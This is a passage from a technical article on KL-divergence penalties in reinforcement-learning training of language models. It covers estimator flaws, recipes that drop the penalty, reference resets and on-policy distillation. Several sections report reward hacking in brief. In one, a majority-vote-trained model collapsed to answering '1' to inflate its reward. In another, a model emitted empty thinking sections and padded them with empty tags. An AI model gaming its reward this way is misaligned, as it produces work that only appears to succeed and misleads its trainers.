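| Before RL | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No KL term | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
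| $k_3$ in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

The runs with $k_1$ in the loss ended up close to those with no KL term, as expected from the mathematics. $k_2$ kept the policy closest to the reference but scored slightly lower than $k_3$. That seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, who found that a correct gradient gave better models. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the tighter constraint. The size of β probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Shah and colleagues reported similar results for Qwen at β = 0.3 and β = 1. The two teams also tested different corrections, $k_2$ in the loss and $k_1$ in the reward, which are not equivalent when applied token by token.

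Some of the improvement that the KL penalty prevented may have been trivial. Before RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 3.5% on a test of multiple-choice science questions, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. It was probably not giving its answers in a form the grader could read. Training on math would fix that, but a strong penalty would preserve the fault along with the rest of the reference model's behavior.

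Shah and colleagues also tested training on responses from policies many updates out of date, a common way to speed up large runs. Without a KL term, training became unstable. Adding one with a β of only 0.005 stabilized it, whether the term was $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. So GRPO's term can stabilize training even where it poorly approximates the intended penalty.

### The missing importance weight

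Trainers often take several updates on one batch of responses. After the first update, the responses come from an old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and no longer represent what the current policy would write. PPO and GRPO correct the reward part of the objective by multiplying it by the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, called an importance weight. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, noticed that GRPO's KL term has no such weight. The corrected term is

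$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\; k_3(y)\right]$$

Suppose that an update has raised the probability of a curt answer from 50% to 60%, while the samples still come from the 50% policy. The true divergence is 0.75 nats, and its derivative with respect to that probability is 2.60. Without the importance weight, $k_3$ averages 0.70 and the derivative computed from the loss is 2.26. With the weight, both the average and the derivative match the true values.

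The weight also matters when the samples are fresh. Its value is then exactly 1, but it still depends on the current policy, so it contributes to the gradient. In the original example, it adds the missing 0.60, raising GRPO's 1.60 to the correct 2.20. Adding the weight therefore corrects the gradient at each token for both fresh and old samples, provided that the program differentiates the weight too. The corrected gradient still does not account for how an early token affects the divergence of later ones.

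Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a family of corrected objectives and tested it on AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition. After 400 steps, their best version scored 44.6% on the 2024 problems and 41.3% on the 2025 problems. GRPO scored 34.6% and 29.0%, and DAPO, which has no KL term, scored 40.6% and 35.1%. Their improvement over GRPO can't be attributed to the missing weight, because they also changed the clipping, filtered the training prompts by difficulty, and periodically replaced the reference with a recent policy. DAPO's lead over GRPO suggests that changes unrelated to correcting the KL term account for a good part of the improvement.

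Some software has adopted corrected forms of the KL term. Liu and colleagues report that the open-source training library OpenRLHF added $k_2$ in the loss, and that two published methods, REINFORCE++ and ProRL, use it. Shah and colleagues list settings that put $k_1$ in the reward in three popular libraries. They found that a fourth, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss.

### A shortcut through the final answer

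Even a correctly estimated KL penalty affects some parts of a response more than others. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) studies a case where the final answer is the easiest part to change, using models trained on math problems without the correct answers. In the majority-vote version, the model writes eight responses to each problem, and a response earns a reward if its final answer matches the most common one.

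One of their lemmas states that a per-token $k_3$ penalty then favors changing the answer over changing the reasoning. The proof is an informal comparison of the penalties for these two changes. $k_3$ is zero where the policy matches the reference and positive elsewhere, and the penalty sums it over all tokens. Changing the reasoning throughout is therefore penalized at hundreds of positions, while changing only the answer is penalized at a few. A policy that changes only its answer can still earn the full reward, because the reward depends only on agreement between answers.

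Suppose that, after some reasoning, the reference would answer "1" with a probability of one in a million. A policy that always gives that answer adds 13.8 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.005, the value Ye and colleagues used, the resulting penalty offsets 0.07 units of reward. If the policy also diverges from the reference by 0.1 nats at each of 1,000 reasoning tokens, that adds another 100 nats and offsets a further 0.5 units.

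Majority voting failed in this way. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to nearly 2, the maximum, while its accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer was 1. In a published example, a model correctly found two numbers that sum to −5/3 but then gave a different final answer. Checking only whether the reasoning looked human would have missed this mismatch.

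Ye and colleagues prevented the collapse by excluding the answer tokens from the update, so the reward could act only through the reasoning. They excluded those tokens from the KL term as well, so the improvement didn't come from a stronger anchor on the answer. They didn't report how the divergence was distributed across tokens or compare values of β, so the experiment confirms the shortcut but doesn't show how much the shape of the penalty contributed to it. Majority voting rewards agreement on any answer, so it would probably encourage the same collapse even without a penalty.

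The lemma should not be applied to ordinary RLVR, where a checker compares the policy's answer with the correct one. The policy can't earn the reward by settling on an arbitrary answer, and it usually has to reason to find the correct one. Changing that reasoning may not require many nats of KL divergence either, since a few early tokens can redirect everything after them, as the Qwen Pilot Team's results on math problems suggest.

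### Which experiments tested the intended penalty

Comparisons of training "with KL" and "without KL" can test very different things, depending on how the program implements the penalty. If it puts $k_1$ in the loss, neither run has an anchor, even though one has a positive β. If it uses GRPO's standard term, the comparison tests a pull toward the reference that weakens, relative to the intended penalty's pull, as the policy moves toward text that the reference would almost never write. If a run with GRPO's term loses a humanlike habit, that is evidence against this version of the penalty but only weak evidence against the intended one. A run that keeps the habit is equally hard to interpret, because GRPO's term resists the disappearance of existing behavior more than the intended penalty does, at least on average.

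The early RLHF results do not have this problem. According to Shah and colleagues, that work used $k_1$, and InstructGPT's training subtracted it from the reward, which gives the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy. A faulty estimator therefore can't explain why InstructGPT lost reading comprehension and translation ability under a KL penalty.

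## Reasoning and agent recipes without the penalty

DeepSeek-R1's training used a KL term, but many groups that tried to reproduce its results left the term out. Three of them published recipes in March 2025. By 2026, developers of agents (models that use tools over many turns) were doing the same. They argue that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, that a reward based on checking answers is hard to exploit, that running a second model as the reference takes a lot of compute, and that models score higher without the penalty. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and most of it comes from scores on math problems.

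### Reasoning models in 2025

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set no explicit limit on how far the policy could move. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5 base models, which have had only pretraining, on about 129,000 math and reasoning problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The objective had no KL term, and clipping had no effect because they made only one policy update per batch of samples. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME problems. DeepSeek's model from the same base had scored 47.0% after about ten times as many training steps.

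*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and university researchers, started from the same 32-billion-parameter model and allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens. It dropped the KL term and loosened PPO's clipping. A token's probability could rise by 28% in each round, instead of the usual 20%, before clipping removed the incentive to raise it further. At that rate, a token that starts with a probability of one in a thousand can pass 50% in 26 rounds instead of 35.

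Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. This version of GRPO no longer divides by the length of a response or by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. They set β to zero throughout. After 27 hours of training on eight GPUs, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model scored 43.3% on the same AIME problems.

*Magistral* (June 2025) describes Mistral's first reasoning model, which was also trained without the penalty. Training could have damaged more abilities in this model than in a base model, because it started from Mistral Medium 3, which could already follow instructions, interpret images and call functions.

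These groups did not decide independently to remove the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues' work as evidence that removing it might improve results. Mistral's changes to GRPO build on all three March recipes, and *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the penalty. There are therefore more recipes without a penalty than tests of removing it.

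### Agents in 2026, and recipes that kept a term

Lambert reports that the penalty is also disappearing from recipes for agents. The developers of GLM-5, a model for coding and agent work, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty or reference policy. TMax, a recipe Lambert co-authored for agents that work in the command line, also sets β to zero.

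Wolfe notes in *GRPO++* that every method in his overview of GRPO improvements omits the KL term. Other recipes keep a KL penalty. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses one when applying RL directly to a range of open base models. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) tested four values of β from 0 to 0.08 for DeepSeek-GRM, a model that judges other models' responses, and found the largest the most stable. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, used a β of 0.001 while testing a reward for concise, relevant answers. According to Lambert, the training library open-instruct currently uses a fixed β of 0.05.

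*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these projects, trained a trillion-parameter model in several stages, with a KL penalty in the first RL stage and none in the second.

| Recipe | Date | Starting model | β | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu and colleagues | March 2025 | Qwen2.5 base, up to 32B | 0 | Better scores, less computation, less tuning |
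| *DAPO* | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B base | 0 | Long reasoning diverges far anyway |
| Dr. GRPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | A rule checks answers; saves memory and computation; may score better |
| *Magistral* | June 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | 0 | Policy diverges anyway; second model costs too much |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | – | 0 | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | – | 0 | – |
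| TMax | 2026 | – | 0 | A small penalty lowered reward |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | March 2025 | Several open base models | Above 0 | Limits departure from the reference |
| DeepSeek-GRM | April 2025 | Gemma-2-27B | 0.08 | Most stable setting |
| Han and colleagues | 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B and others | 0.001 | Preserves the base model's abilities |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, Tang and colleagues | July 2026 | Trillion-parameter base model | Above 0, then 0 | Stability first, exploration later |

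The entries for GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax come from Lambert's lecture, which does not name their starting models.

### Whether long reasoning has to move far

DAPO argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning can diverge a great deal from its starting point. That conclusion doesn't quite follow from the divergence alone. The penalty is an obstacle if good reasoning requires the policy to move that far, but some of the movement may be worth preventing if it happens only because nothing restrains the policy. Mistral similarly argues that policies trained with GRPO diverge substantially even with the penalty, but this may only mean that GRPO's version of the KL term is too weak.

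How much a penalty discourages long reasoning depends on the divergence per token. Over 10,000 tokens, 0.1 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is then 1, which cancels the reward for a right answer when rewards are 0 or 1. At 0.001 nats per token, the total is 10 nats and the penalty is only 0.01. DAPO explains in a short paragraph why it drops the penalty, but doesn't give a figure for the divergence per token. The Qwen Pilot Team's results, described earlier, suggest that DAPO changes the next-token distribution at only a few positions.

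Some of the behavior attributed to RL may already be present in the starting model. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. It often questioned its own work, in one case writing "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking." If a base model questioned its work in one response out of ten, making it do so every time would require only 2.3 nats of KL divergence, although sustaining useful reflection for thousands of tokens would require more.

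Tang and colleagues, by contrast, say that a base model rarely works step by step and gives reasoning tokens very low probabilities. Yet they kept the KL penalty in the stage that had to change this and removed it once the model could reason, which is the opposite of the order DAPO's argument would suggest.

Between the two stages, they selected the shortest correct solutions from the first-stage model, cut the redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. This supervised step had no KL penalty either. It moved the base model much of the way toward long reasoning before the second RL stage began, so the absence of a penalty in that stage is weak evidence of how far the final model moved from pretraining in total.

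The clearest evidence that a penalty can hinder learning comes from a much smaller model. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers step by step, then used RL to teach it longer numbers. Success depended on a few critical tokens, where the model had to handle an extra digit but tended to proceed as though the number were shorter. With an ordinary KL penalty, the probability of a correct choice on these tokens rose during training but often fell back to its starting value. The researchers used $k_2$, an estimator that gives the correct gradient when placed in the loss, so the fault in GRPO's term can't explain this.

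Despite the title, they did not remove the penalty. They multiplied it at each token by a measure of how certain the reference was:

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max} - H(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value, and $k$ controls how strongly certainty matters. Take a vocabulary of 20 characters and $k$ = 10. Where the reference is 99% sure of one character and gives the rest to another, the penalty keeps 83% of its strength. Where it is split evenly between two characters, the penalty keeps only 7%. With this change, a model pretrained on numbers of up to seven digits learned eight-digit addition much better than with the ordinary penalty.

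The modified penalty can permit new reasoning while keeping some of the anchor. But it may loosen the anchor in the wrong places for someone who hopes to preserve values. If the reference is equally likely to begin a candid answer or a flattering one, it is uncertain at the token that shows the model's disposition, so the penalty would be weakest there.

### Whether a checked answer is safe to optimize

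One reason for the penalty is that reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar text. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this reason disappears when a fixed rule checks the answer, because the rule works the same way on any text. Hu and colleagues add that a simple rule cannot be exploited. Lambert makes the more cautious claim that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

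Much of this reliability comes from choosing problems that are easy to check. Hu and colleagues excluded multiple-choice and proof problems. The DAPO team rewrote questions so that every answer was an integer, because a program can misread more complicated expressions. Code is harder to check. Mistral ran each program against 20 tests. When the known solutions mostly agreed with each other but none passed a test, the company assumed the test was wrong and replaced its expected result with the solutions' most common output. If that output is wrong, training rewards programs that make the same mistake.

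Models can exploit rule-based rewards. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that sometimes left its thinking section empty and wrote only an answer, which still satisfied the required format. When the researchers added a length reward, some responses contained extra pairs of empty thinking and answer tags instead of more reasoning.

Even a perfect check on the final answer does not constrain the text before it. Tang and colleagues found that a straightforward application of RL to base models produced reasoning that people struggled to follow. In Mistral's early experiments, responses often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words.

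Mistral addressed language switching with another reward. It translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. According to *Magistral*, this stopped most of the switching. Such a reward is more direct than a KL penalty, but it protects only a behavior that someone has noticed and can measure, while a KL penalty also covers behaviors nobody thought to list, though often weakly.

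The argument for removing the penalty also weakens as RL expands beyond math. Wolfe describes RL training for Olmo 3, an open model, that includes general chat alongside math, code and instruction following. A simple rule can't determine whether a chat response is good, so having a reliable math checker doesn't justify dropping the penalty in chat training.

### What a second model costs

The reference policy uses memory and computation. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter reference takes up 64 GB. Training the policy typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer state, or about 512 GB for a policy of the same size. The reference must also process every sampled token, which takes roughly a third of the computation needed to train on that token. The reference does not generate text, which is often the slowest part of RL.

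The overhead of keeping a reference model is significant but not prohibitive. Tang and colleagues used one during the first RL stage of their trillion-parameter model, where a second copy would take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Mistral called the overhead unjustified after concluding that its policy would diverge anyway. The overhead is a good reason to remove a penalty that does nothing useful, but it isn't evidence that the penalty does nothing.

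Removing the KL term also saves researchers time, though this saving is smaller. Hu and colleagues point out that it leaves one fewer setting to tune and makes the program simpler.

### Whether scores are higher without it

We should expect any penalty to lower the reward somewhat. We learn more by testing the trained models on new problems and checking whether any advantage lasts.

Hu and colleagues compared four versions of their 7-billion-parameter model, trained with a KL penalty in the reward, with a KL loss, with both, and with neither. The version with neither had the best average on two math tests and a graduate-level science test, and its responses grew longest. They plotted these results as curves but gave no table of numbers. In a second comparison, on a Llama 3.1 model that had already learned from long solutions, training without the KL loss again worked best.

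DAPO scored 50% on AIME, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. In the published breakdown, the gain comes from changes in clipping, sampling, averaging the loss and handling overlong responses. The breakdown has no entry for removing the KL term, so the improvement is not a result about the penalty.

Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with three rewards, testing each with β at 0.001 and at zero, and averaged accuracy over five sets of math problems. Plain GRPO rewarded only correctness. GRPO-O1 also rewarded short answers, and SA-GRPO rewarded answers that depended closely on the question.

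| | Accuracy with KL | Accuracy without KL | Tokens with KL | Tokens without KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.37% | 53.97% | 763 | 779 |
| GRPO-O1 | 52.64% | 52.82% | 572 | 634 |
| SA-GRPO | 54.13% | 53.31% | 602 | 560 |

Removing the penalty raised accuracy slightly for two rewards and lowered it for the third, and the three differences nearly cancel out. With plain GRPO, about two-thirds of the gain came from a single set of grade-school problems. The model without the penalty solved three fewer of the 933 past AIME problems. The table gives one figure for each setting and no margin of error, so differences this small may not mean much.

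Han and colleagues interpret the small gap as a sign that training stays close to the base model even without the penalty. But a β of 0.001 is so low that one unit of reward can offset 1,000 nats of KL divergence, and these responses averaged fewer than 800 tokens. The experiment therefore compared a negligible penalty with no penalty. The earlier experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed that a much stronger penalty, with β = 0.5, makes more difference.

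Whether removing the penalty helps can also depend on how long training runs. *APO* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty on a model that reasons about images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher at most points in training on MathVista, a test of visual math. Later its score began to fall, while the score of the model with the penalty kept rising. *APO* attributes the decline to forgetting.

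Other projects could not train reliably without the penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that removing it easily led to collapse, while a β of only 0.0001 prevented collapse. DeepSeek-GRM's performance tended to collapse on a few test categories when β was too small.

It is surprising that a β of 0.0001 could help, since one unit of reward could then offset 10,000 nats of KL divergence. This may be because GRPO's usual estimator pulls very strongly on tokens whose probability has fallen close to zero. At this β, the pull on a token that has fallen from 1% to one in a million is about 1, roughly as strong as the push from a typical reward. If so, the penalty does more to prevent a sudden loss of variety than to anchor the policy as a whole.

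In TMax, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so Lambert and his co-authors set β to zero. That choice is reasonable if the goal is a capable command-line agent and there are other ways to keep training stable. Someone trying to preserve the starting model's habits might have kept the penalty.

### Limits on drift from the sampler

Agent training has drawn attention to a different kind of divergence, between the two programs in which large RL systems usually run the model. One generates responses quickly, and the other computes updates. Tang and colleagues explain that the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities because of differences in numerical precision. This matters most when updates are meant to make rare tokens more common, and the errors can build up until training collapses.

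The two programs may also have different versions of the model. In Mistral's system, the program that generates responses never waits for training to finish. It receives new weights while responses are in progress, so several versions of the model may contribute to a single response.

The importance weight for each token is $\pi/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the model that generated the samples and $\pi$ is the model in training. The update becomes unreliable when the two differ too much. Lambert reports that in TMax, training was stable when the agent took fewer than five turns and became less stable beyond ten. He concludes that for agents, the dangerous drift is away from the sampler, not the initial model. This would explain why a KL penalty toward the initial model only partly helped. The penalty slows changes to the policy, which probably reduces the gap to the sampler, but it does not limit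 that gap directly.

Newer methods do. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) estimates the divergence between $\pi$ and $\mu$ at each token and excludes tokens where it is too large. It uses total variation distance, simplified to two outcomes: the sampled token and everything else. The distance is then just the change in the sampled token's probability:

$$\mathrm{TV} = |\pi(a) - \mu(a)|$$

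Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. The ratio of new to old probability is 10, far outside PPO's usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, although the probability rose by only 0.09 percentage points. If another token falls from 90% to 75%, its ratio is 0.83, which is inside the band, although its probability fell by 15 percentage points. PPO therefore clips the first change but not the second. A limit on total variation would restrict the second change instead, because it depends on how much probability moves.

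GLM-5 uses a method called IcePop for the same purpose, and Kimi K3 uses an interval for $\log(\pi/\mu)$. If that interval ran from −0.5 to 0.5, a token twice as likely under $\pi$ as under $\mu$ would fall outside it, because log 2 is about 0.69. According to Lambert, both methods remove such tokens' gradients altogether, whereas PPO's clipping is one-sided and keeps a token's gradient if the update would bring its ratio back toward 1. Tang and colleagues instead cap the ratio from above but let every token contribute to the update.

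### Small steps without a fixed point

None of these methods anchors the policy to its starting point, because the sampler keeps receiving new weights. As with PPO's clipping, many small updates can add up to a large change. Even if each round could change a token's probability by at most 0.02, 50 rounds could raise it from 0.001 to nearly 1. Hu and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model for 1,200 steps.

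A sampler-based limit also cannot undo drift. Among equally rewarded responses, a KL penalty pushes the policy toward the reference's proportions, while a limit on distance from the sampler only keeps the policy near the proportions it most recently reached. If a model gradually becomes curter over hundreds of updates, each version is close to the one before, so nothing in the objective reverses the change.

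A policy trained without a fixed anchor can still stay close to its starting model. Lambert shows a run on OLMo-2-7B, an open base model, with the KL coefficient β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he considers healthy. Once the policy has learned what the reward favors, the reward no longer pushes it to change, though noise may still shift it.

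The OLMo run also shows that researchers can measure divergence without penalizing it. Lambert says that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, so researchers can still use the measurement to decide whether to stop a run. But measuring divergence requires keeping a copy of the starting model, which gives up some of the savings from removing the penalty. Kimi K3's recipe has no reference policy, so its developers would have to make this measurement separately.

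### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed whether they use a KL penalty toward a reference policy in training their current models. *DAPO*, published in March 2025, says that OpenAI's account of its reasoning model o1 concealed key training details. The InstructGPT paper describes a KL penalty, but it dates from 2022.

The open recipes are a poor guide to what these companies do now. A company that trains on human preferences as well as checked answers still has to keep the policy from exploiting a learned reward, and one with more hardware may care less about the compute and memory a reference model takes. It could also combine a cap on the ratio to the sampler with a KL penalty toward a frozen model, as Tang and colleagues did in their first stage.

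## Moving the reference

Some recipes keep the KL penalty but change the reference policy during training. In a reference reset, a recent copy of the policy becomes the new reference, so the measured divergence drops to zero and the penalty then applies to drift from that copy. As Zhang and colleagues note, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can stand for the previous policy, the initial SFT model or some other prior. The formula is the same in each case, but the choice of reference determines which behavior the penalty preserves.

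### NVIDIA's long runs

NVIDIA used resets in two projects in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover newer methods, describes the first, Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL). According to the survey, ordinary RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the growing divergence from a fixed reference eventually dominates the objective. ProRL periodically resets the reference and clears the optimizer's state, which holds running averages of past gradients.

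Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, used the same method on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason. They trained it with β = 0.0001 for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in math, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

They thought that DAPO's reason for dropping the penalty applied mostly to base models. Their own model could already reason coherently, so they expected the penalty to help keep training stable and responses varied. (Mistral also started from a fine-tuned model and decided the opposite.)

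GRPO gets little training signal when the policy always writes nearly the same thing. Without a KL penalty, the policy's entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. A KL penalty with a coefficient β of 0.0001, DAPO's looser clipping and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced the fall somewhat, while a higher sampling temperature only delayed it. The final recipe combined the KL penalty with DAPO's clipping.

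Training consisted of eight runs in sequence. When the researchers extended the first run, its score on programming-contest problems dropped sharply. They reset the reference and the optimizer without changing the other settings, and validation scores began to rise again. They reset twice more in the sixth and seventh runs, when they also doubled the number of responses per problem to 32. They generally reset when scores fell or stopped improving, which sometimes coincided with a jump in the KL divergence.

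Even at 0.1 nats per token, a penalty with β = 0.0001 comes to 0.08 for an 8,000-token response, which seems too small to dominate the objective. *Scaling Up RL* uses GRPO's usual KL term, which pulls strongly on tokens the policy has almost stopped producing, and that pull may again explain the penalty's influence. Resetting the reference removes the pull immediately, because the new reference also rarely produces those tokens. But the researchers always cleared the optimizer at the same time, so we can't tell which change helped.

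The model improved on its starting point by an average of 14.7% in math, 13.9% in coding, 54.8% in logic puzzles, 25.1% in science and 18.1% in instruction following. The results section gives slightly higher figures for math, science and instruction following. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from formatting, since the original model kept putting its answers in a LaTeX box instead of the required tags. The researchers did not train a comparison model for as long without the penalty or without resets, so the gains can only be attributed to the training recipe as a whole.

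### Other moving references

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained models to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. They penalized divergence from a reference policy that they updated over training, and called this standard practice in policy gradient methods. Such a penalty mainly limits how quickly the policy changes, as PPO's clipping does.

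*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes training a model to reason increasingly in a new language. Late in training, when the target reasoning is almost entirely in that language, the method resets the reference and applies a KL penalty. A penalty based on an earlier reference would have discouraged the model from using the new language. Removing the reset and the penalty together lowered performance substantially, but this doesn't show how much each contributed.

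### Resets and weaker penalties

Suppose that training reaches the optimum in every round, with the same reward and the same β. The first round multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The second round starts from that result and multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original reference. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this is also the optimum of a single run at β/$k$ with the reference left in place.

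In the earlier example, the reference gave response C once in a thousand tries. At β = 2, one round raises its probability to only 1%. Three more rounds at the same β, each using the previous round's policy as its reference, raise it to 11%, 57% and 93%. A single run at β = 0.5 from the original reference would also have reached 93%. No round moves the policy more than 0.7 nats from its current reference, but the final policy is 6.2 nats from the original one.

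In practice, resets did more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarize Reddit posts and used a separate reward model as the true judge. These are the percentages of summaries that it preferred to the reference summaries in the dataset:

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
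| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With the smaller Pythia model, neither a fixed β nor a schedule that lowered β over time matched the resets. The researchers attribute this to long rounds, which continue after the reward levels off and let the policy settle where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. They found that the reward model was more accurate there. The comparison with β/$k$ is only approximate, because they put the KL term in the loss, where the usual estimator does not lead to the optimum in the formula. On a second task, following general instructions, resets beat an ordinary penalty at only one of three model sizes.

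Resets can therefore produce better summaries, but they let the policy move further from where it started.

### One nat at a time

The same thing can happen under a KL budget. Suppose that a pretrained model shows some behavior in one response out of a million. Training then has three stages, and each may end up to 1 nat from the model that the previous stage produced. The bound on rare events gives the highest probability that the behavior could reach:

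| Stage | Probability before | Probability after | KL from the stage's reference | KL from the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 1 nat | 1 nat |
| 2 | 9.5% | 68% | 1 nat | 8.7 nats |
| 3 | 68% | 100% | 0.4 nats | 13.8 nats |

Going directly from one in a million to certainty takes 13.8 nats, but the three stages total only 2.4 nats. With a fixed reference, the penalty would continue to reflect how rare the behavior was in the pretrained model. Once the reference moves, divergence is measured from 9.5%, so raising the probability further adds much less to it.

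This is the worst case. It requires the reward to favor the behavior at every stage and training to use nearly the whole KL budget on it. But a trainer who checked that each stage stayed within 1 nat would see nothing wrong.

### References in an ordinary pipeline

A pipeline can move the reference without anyone deciding to reset it. Post-training usually has several stages, and each one that uses a KL penalty tends to take the previous stage's output as its reference. If three stages have rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ and each reaches its optimum, the final policy is

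$$\pi_3(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r_1(y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(y)}{\beta_2} + \frac{r_3(y)}{\beta_3}\right)$$

Small biases add up when the rewards share them. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.046 multiplies the odds of a habit by 10, though it corresponds to a predicted preference of only 51%. If three reward models all have this bias, a habit that appeared in one response in a thousand ends up in about half of responses.

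The formula also shows that an ideal pipeline would preserve the pretrained model's relative probabilities for any two responses that earn the same reward at every stage, however often the reference moved. Real training is noisier. If one stage accidentally makes a model curter, that curter model becomes the next stage's reference, and the penalty then discourages a return to the original style.

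SFT stages further weaken the link to pretraining because they usually have no penalty toward the earlier model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model whose SFT data came largely from other language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and several Qwen models. Its developers left the KL term out of the RL stages that followed. A KL penalty toward the SFT model would have held the policy close to a model trained on machine-written answers.

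### An earlier checkpoint as the teacher

A reference policy can also be used to undo changes. If the reward is zero everywhere, the penalized objective contains only the KL term, and its optimum is the reference itself. Training on this objective pulls a changed model back toward an earlier one. This is a form of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores every token. The score is

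$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by Kevin Lu, explains that this can take a one-line change to RL code that already has a KL penalty, because only the reference model has to change. The version in the post ignores each token's effect on later ones, as does GRPO's KL loss.

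The company tested the method on an assistant that had to learn its internal documents. It started with Qwen3-8B, which could already follow instructions, and continued training it on the documents. Some versions mixed in chat responses written by the original Qwen3-8B to reduce forgetting. No mixture fully preserved the model's score on IF-eval, a test of instruction following. The company then took the model trained on 70% documents and 30% chat, and distilled it with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher:

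| | Questions about the documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70–30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the 70–30 model had lost on IF-eval. The model's knowledge of the documents also improved, although the teacher knew almost nothing about them. The knowledge probably survived because the prompts came from a general chat and instruction dataset, so the KL term did not directly push the student toward the teacher's ignorance of the documents. The same narrow coverage was a weakness of InstructGPT's penalty.

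Another experiment shows the value of a fixed target. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own responses, which should have changed nothing on average, but the model got worse at following instructions. According to the company, any finite batch of responses differs slightly from the model's full distribution, so each update moves the model a little, and the errors accumulate. In on-policy distillation, the teacher stays fixed while the student keeps writing new responses, so later updates can correct earlier errors.

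### Restoring what later stages erased

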